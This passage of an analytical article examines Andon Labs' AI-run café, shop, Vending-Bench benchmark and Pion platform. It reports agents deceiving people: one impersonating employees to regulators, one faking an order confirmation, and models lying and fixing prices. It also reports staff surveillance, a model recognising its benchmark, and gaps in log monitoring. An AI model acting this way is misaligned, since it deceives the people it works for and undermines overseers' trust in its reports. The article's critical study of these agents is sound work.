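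A day later, Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, turned these figures into a Futurism headline saying the AI was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. The article mentioned set-up costs but blamed "needless supplies" for the spending. Mona, the agent in charge, did order 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, but nobody reported that such orders cost anywhere near $16,000.

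PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) followed on 15 May. Its headline was based only on revenue, which was 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in the first fourteen days. But the article also reported that Mona had missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and wasted $106 on delivery fees by placing ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

Sales appear to have slowed. The café took about $330 a day in its first two weeks. If the Associated Press total was current when Brooks published it, sales then fell to roughly $100 a day. PYMNTS described two one-off deals, one for 300 free coffees and one for naming a pastry after a start-up, worth $1,269 in total. If the revenue for the first two weeks includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

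The spending looks less alarming given the $13,000 deposit that PYMNTS mentioned. If the deposit came out of Mona's budget, it would account for most of the missing money, and the café might get it back. Even so, the $6,000 loss Petersson reported is more consistent with Futurism's pessimism than with a boom.

### What the agents did unprompted

The cartels happened in a simulation, and the dismissal needed several human prompts. Some less famous incidents are stronger evidence for the warning, because they affected real people and nobody seems to have asked for them. In one, Luna watched its staff through security cameras and tightened the rules on phones after seeing an employee use one during a slow hour. PYMNTS reported that Petersson called that moment "dystopian".

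Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, and one of its emergency orders arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Responsibility for the emails is also unclear, since the two employees could have been blamed for statements they never made.

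The café's agent also acted more independently in hiring than in firing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers by itself. These were management tasks, and Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, told Brooks that "the middle bosses" should worry about their jobs. Anthropic had made a similar suggestion a year earlier.

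## What Petersson and Backlund say, and the doubts about it

Petersson and Backlund expect agents to run whole companies, whoever builds them. On The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, Backlund argued that once agents work a thousand times faster than people, companies will have no incentive to wait for human approval. He thought nobody was really preparing for this, so Andon Labs would set up agent-run companies a few at a time, see what went wrong and build controls around them. On its Y Combinator profile, the company says more bluntly that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

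Petersson told Labenz that automating only part of a business gains little, because the remaining people become "extreme bottlenecks". Most start-ups automate the tasks that models already do well, while Andon Labs hands the whole business over to them. Petersson uses the failures to judge how far off full autonomy is.

This argument fits some businesses better than others. An agent that writes software may lose most of its speed waiting for a person, but a shop waits days for candles to arrive anyway, so a ten-minute check of the order adds little delay. Andon Labs has also relied on the kind of oversight dismissed in its profile. When Labenz asked where a human check would help most, Backlund chose outgoing email. Petersson then described an agent that wrote an email asking someone at MIT for language-processing algorithms to stock in its vending machine, with a stated budget of $1 million.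 Staff stopped the email. Backlund said they also stepped in on big purchases, and would let agents spend up to a limit without approval once the models improved.

### Why a business and not an exam

In June 2026 Petersson explained on a podcast for AI engineers, Latent Space's *Reality* (2026), why he prefers testing agents with businesses to using exam-style benchmarks. Profit has no upper limit, while exam scores stop at 100%, and near the top a one-point difference may only reflect faults in the questions. He also said he learns more from the messages an agent sends during a long run than from its final score, and called it "very wasteful" to throw those messages away.

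He had made a related point to Labenz, who suggested that agents mainly lacked memory, and that one able to absorb a company's emails and records might do an employee's job. Petersson disagreed, saying that a model will know something is illegal if you ask it directly, but people can still trick it into doing it. The forged board minutes at The Wall Street Journal later that year supported his point.

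The founders disagreed about how realistic their office shops were. Petersson thought the simulation was closer to ordinary trade than the real machine was, because AI researchers treated the machine as a mascot and a challenge. Backlund replied that people will try to fool any agent they can chat with. A clerk at Andon Market gave Backlund some support, telling Alex Heath of Sources in *What happens when AI runs a store* that the most consistent thing customers do is haggle with Luna. But those customers know Luna is an AI, and Petersson's point was about people who don't know they are dealing with one.

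The simulation also had flaws, and Labenz spotted one that affected Grok 4's winning score. The first Vending-Bench limited how many actions a model could take but not how many days it could run, and nobody told the models this. Grok 4 often skipped ahead to the next day, which gave it far more simulated time to make sales. Labenz estimated that it had made four times as much as the human volunteer over five times as many days. Petersson accepted that earnings per day might be the better measure, and Backlund said the best models were closer together than they appeared in the table.

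They conceded slightly too much. Every player starts with $500, and excluding that money, Grok 4's average profit was about twelve times the volunteer's. By Labenz's count of days, Grok 4 still earned more than twice as much per day as the volunteer. Vending-Bench 2 avoids the problem of unequal run lengths by setting every run at one year.

Petersson also admitted that the automatic reminders to continue the mission may have contributed to the early breakdowns. He said that if a model gets confused by something so small, "we're pretty far from superintelligence". That is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of ability, but a weaker defence of the stories about each model's temperament, because the reminders may have caused the odd behaviour.

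### What the jokes are for

Petersson told Latent Space that the company chooses projects by asking "what is fun?", and that a real vending machine sounded fun and "maybe also scientifically useful". He and Backlund laugh at the same incidents as the press, but they disagree with the sceptical reporters about what a failure shows. Tom's Hardware saw an AI that could not run a business, while Petersson sees a program doing far more than people expect of a chatbot.

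He made this case on ACCESS, a podcast that Heath co-hosts. He said most people wonder how AIs could take over the world "if they're just chatbots", and he wants to point to something real that is "way more than a chatbot". In 2025 he had described informing the public as perhaps a side quest, but by June 2026 he was calling it part of the company's mission. Leib (2026) put the message more mildly for ABC News in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, reporting that the founders see the shop as a peek at the future.

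To check out at Andon Market, customers must pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they are buying. Sources reported that the shop has no technical need for this, but Andon Labs wants people to experience paying an AI.

The founders are sometimes no more careful than the press in telling these stories. On both podcasts, Petersson said the agent emailed the FBI because it had tried to close its business and was then charged fees. Like CBS, he left out the misread delivery date that started the trouble. He also called Anthropic's models "very emotional". Backlund said Claudius had tried to get Andon Labs fired after objecting to his short, informal messages, an account close to Engadget's version of that threat.

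Comedy is also a risky way to deliver a warning, because someone who hears that an AI manager bought far too many candles may well feel reassured.

### What they expect and what they concede

According to Sources, Petersson is planning his life as if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) were a couple of years away. He has not bought a home in Sweden, because he wants to stay mobile, and he does not bother to optimise his finances. He also worries that Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, does not cover AIs that employ people.

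According to a job advertisement on Y Combinator, models will be useful by 2027 without the software that companies are building around them, apart from safety protocols. Results from Project Vend so far suggest otherwise, since much of the improvement in its second phase came from better tools. Petersson allowed for this in 2025, when he told Labenz that even very capable agents would keep using good tools for a while because building their own might be harder.

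Both founders are frank about the limits of their current agents. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. Sceptics in the press had reached the same conclusion two months earlier.

By June 2026 Backlund thought an agent could run a simple online business, but he called the kinds it could run "sloppy". When the founders told their office agent to make some money, it signed up to TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer to try to profit from the difference in price. It also started a design studio and tried to sell graphics files for $100. Petersson said it was "not providing any value", and that he was more interested in when an agent could start a business that provides value.

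They were cautious about Luna too. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Backlund said Luna could buy stock, set prices and find staff, but might lack "a strategic element" needed to make money. Retail Owners Institute, a website for shopkeepers, quoted this and added, "Do you think??! The pros do make it look easy!" Backlund's comment resembles Petersson's remark about the overwhelmed agent at Fortune, since both describe an agent that can do each task but struggles to do the whole job.

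### Inside Andon Market

Reporters who visited in April mostly judged Luna by the store's stock. Heather Knight's article for The New York Times, which The Star also ran as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), described empty front windows, no sign outside, no price tags and candles in every size and smell. The store had two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Shop! Association, a retail trade group, highlighted Knight's finding that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

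Axios said the shop looked like any other boutique and called it "part store and part social experiment". Bloomberg also described the goods as unremarkable, though it mentioned several books about AI, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Heath went to find out whether the place was a stunt or a working shop and decided it was "somewhere in between".

Luna's shop had lost around $13,000 by late April, according to Bloomberg, which reported that Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Retail Owners Institute put the shop's revenue at that stage at $2,000, enough to cover about eight days' rent. But new shops often lose money in their first weeks, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison. The losses show that Luna is not yet a good shopkeeper, but not how much worse it is than an inexperienced person with the same premises and budget.

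The clerk Heath met said her job interview with Luna, by phone, had gone smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna mentioned being an AI only towards the end. Months later, another clerk told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) includes his comments.

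Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers, while he and his colleagues did the physical work. When Luna told him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the instruction to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He was about an hour into his shift, and the only two customers had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

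His account qualifies the claim, which Fortune attributed to Petersson, that the businesses have no human "decision-makers". A clerk who chooses which of his manager's instructions to follow is making decisions, and sensible ones. Luna still does a large part of the work of running a shop, such as ordering and correspondence, without help. But the calm and order that some visitors notice are partly the work of the human staff.

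### Who made the decisions?

Hacker News readers wanted firmer evidence, and one asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. Andon Market's blog replied in Luna's voice. "Most of the comments are skeptical, which is fair," says the post, *On Running a Real Business*. It claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that Luna asks "the Board" when stuck. Its examples from that week include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards.

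An agent's own account is weak evidence of its independence, especially when the agent later lost track of its staff handbook. A dated list showing which person or agent made each decision would be stronger evidence than any blog post.

Anthropic's report on Project Vend left out the agent's notes, and Andon Labs' publications are incomplete too. Andon Labs warns in its 2025 safety report that the examples may not show the full conversation history. The founders publish unusually long extracts and commentary alongside their scores, but they choose the extracts. They also told Latent Space that they skim the logs, sometimes have models read them, and are "probably missing some things".

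### The charge of publicity

Barmann wrote that Andon Market had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admitted that his coverage was helping the company. According to PYMNTS, the company says that the shop is not a commercial venture, and that it exists to document what agents do with real money and authority and to expose failures before other companies use such agents without oversight.

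Barmann's charge and the company's answer are largely compatible. Petersson says he wants the public to notice, so attracting reporters is part of the shop's purpose. Luna has sought publicity too, giving a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a YouTube video about the shop, though it refused an NBC News reporter a similar deal for a candle.

Exaggeration is a better reason to criticize Andon Labs than publicity is. Andon Market's home page calls the shop "AI-owned" and describes Luna as its owner, although Andon Labs signed the lease and put up the money. The company's job advertisement calls the first vending machine "a huge hit". It was popular with the press and Anthropic's staff, but it lost money. Andon Labs is more candid in its research posts than on the pages meant to attract shoppers and recruits.

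### Paid by the companies it tests

Andon Labs' income comes from AI companies, which pay to learn how their models behave. Labenz asked whether Petersson's appearance at the Grok 4 launch had helped shield xAI from criticism of its safety record, which Labenz thought was poor. Petersson replied that this would be a fair criticism if Andon Labs had presented Vending-Bench as proof that a model was safe. He doubted that xAI realised the test had anything to do with safety.

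He was less sure about the effect on his own judgement. He said xAI probably would not have invited him if Grok had come fourth, and he did not know "what that does to our subconsciousness". He hopes to make the tests so standard that a company will attract suspicion if it leaves out its score.

In the same interview, Petersson said the company's monitoring had so far found nothing worrying, but soon afterwards Backlund described an agent that had falsely told a customer an order was on its way. When the founders asked for proof, the agent sent itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it to them. Backlund first said this was not outright deception, then that he supposed it was. Labenz called it deception without hesitation.

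Andon Labs has been much tougher since. In 2026 it accused several of Anthropic's models of lying and fixing prices, although Anthropic was one of its earliest customers. Petersson told ACCESS that Anthropic "really took it seriously" and wanted to fix the problem. Rivals can also use such findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared the benchmark results for GPT-5.5 to mock Anthropic.

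### Pion

Andon Labs gained another commercial interest in September 2026 when it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company without human help. Slashdot quoted the announcement, which says Andon Labs is opening the platform behind its own businesses to anyone. Pion's agents can use email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser. Pion is currently a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs says it wants to run "many more real-world experiments" than it could manage alone.

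That reason fits what the founders said before. Nobody can learn much about agents in general from one boutique and one café, and other people's businesses would supply more cases. Backlund had also told Labenz in 2025 that profitable AI-run organisations might one day become separate companies. He called this a likely side effect that should not distract from the work on safety.

But Pion fits less easily with the safety plan Petersson described in the same interview. He wanted new models to work first in Andon Labs' own businesses, where the company could watch them closely, before their wide release. Pion will put agents in other people's businesses, and the founders already miss things in their own logs. How closely Andon Labs monitors those businesses, and whether it can stop an agent, matters more than the number of experiments.

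Pion also changes Andon Labs' incentive to publicise bad news. An agent that bankrupts a vending machine makes a good story for a research firm, but it may put off customers for a product that runs companies. So far the company has still published unfavourable findings, reporting since the announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, which casts doubt on its best-known benchmark. Having to report failures in businesses run on Pion would test its openness more.
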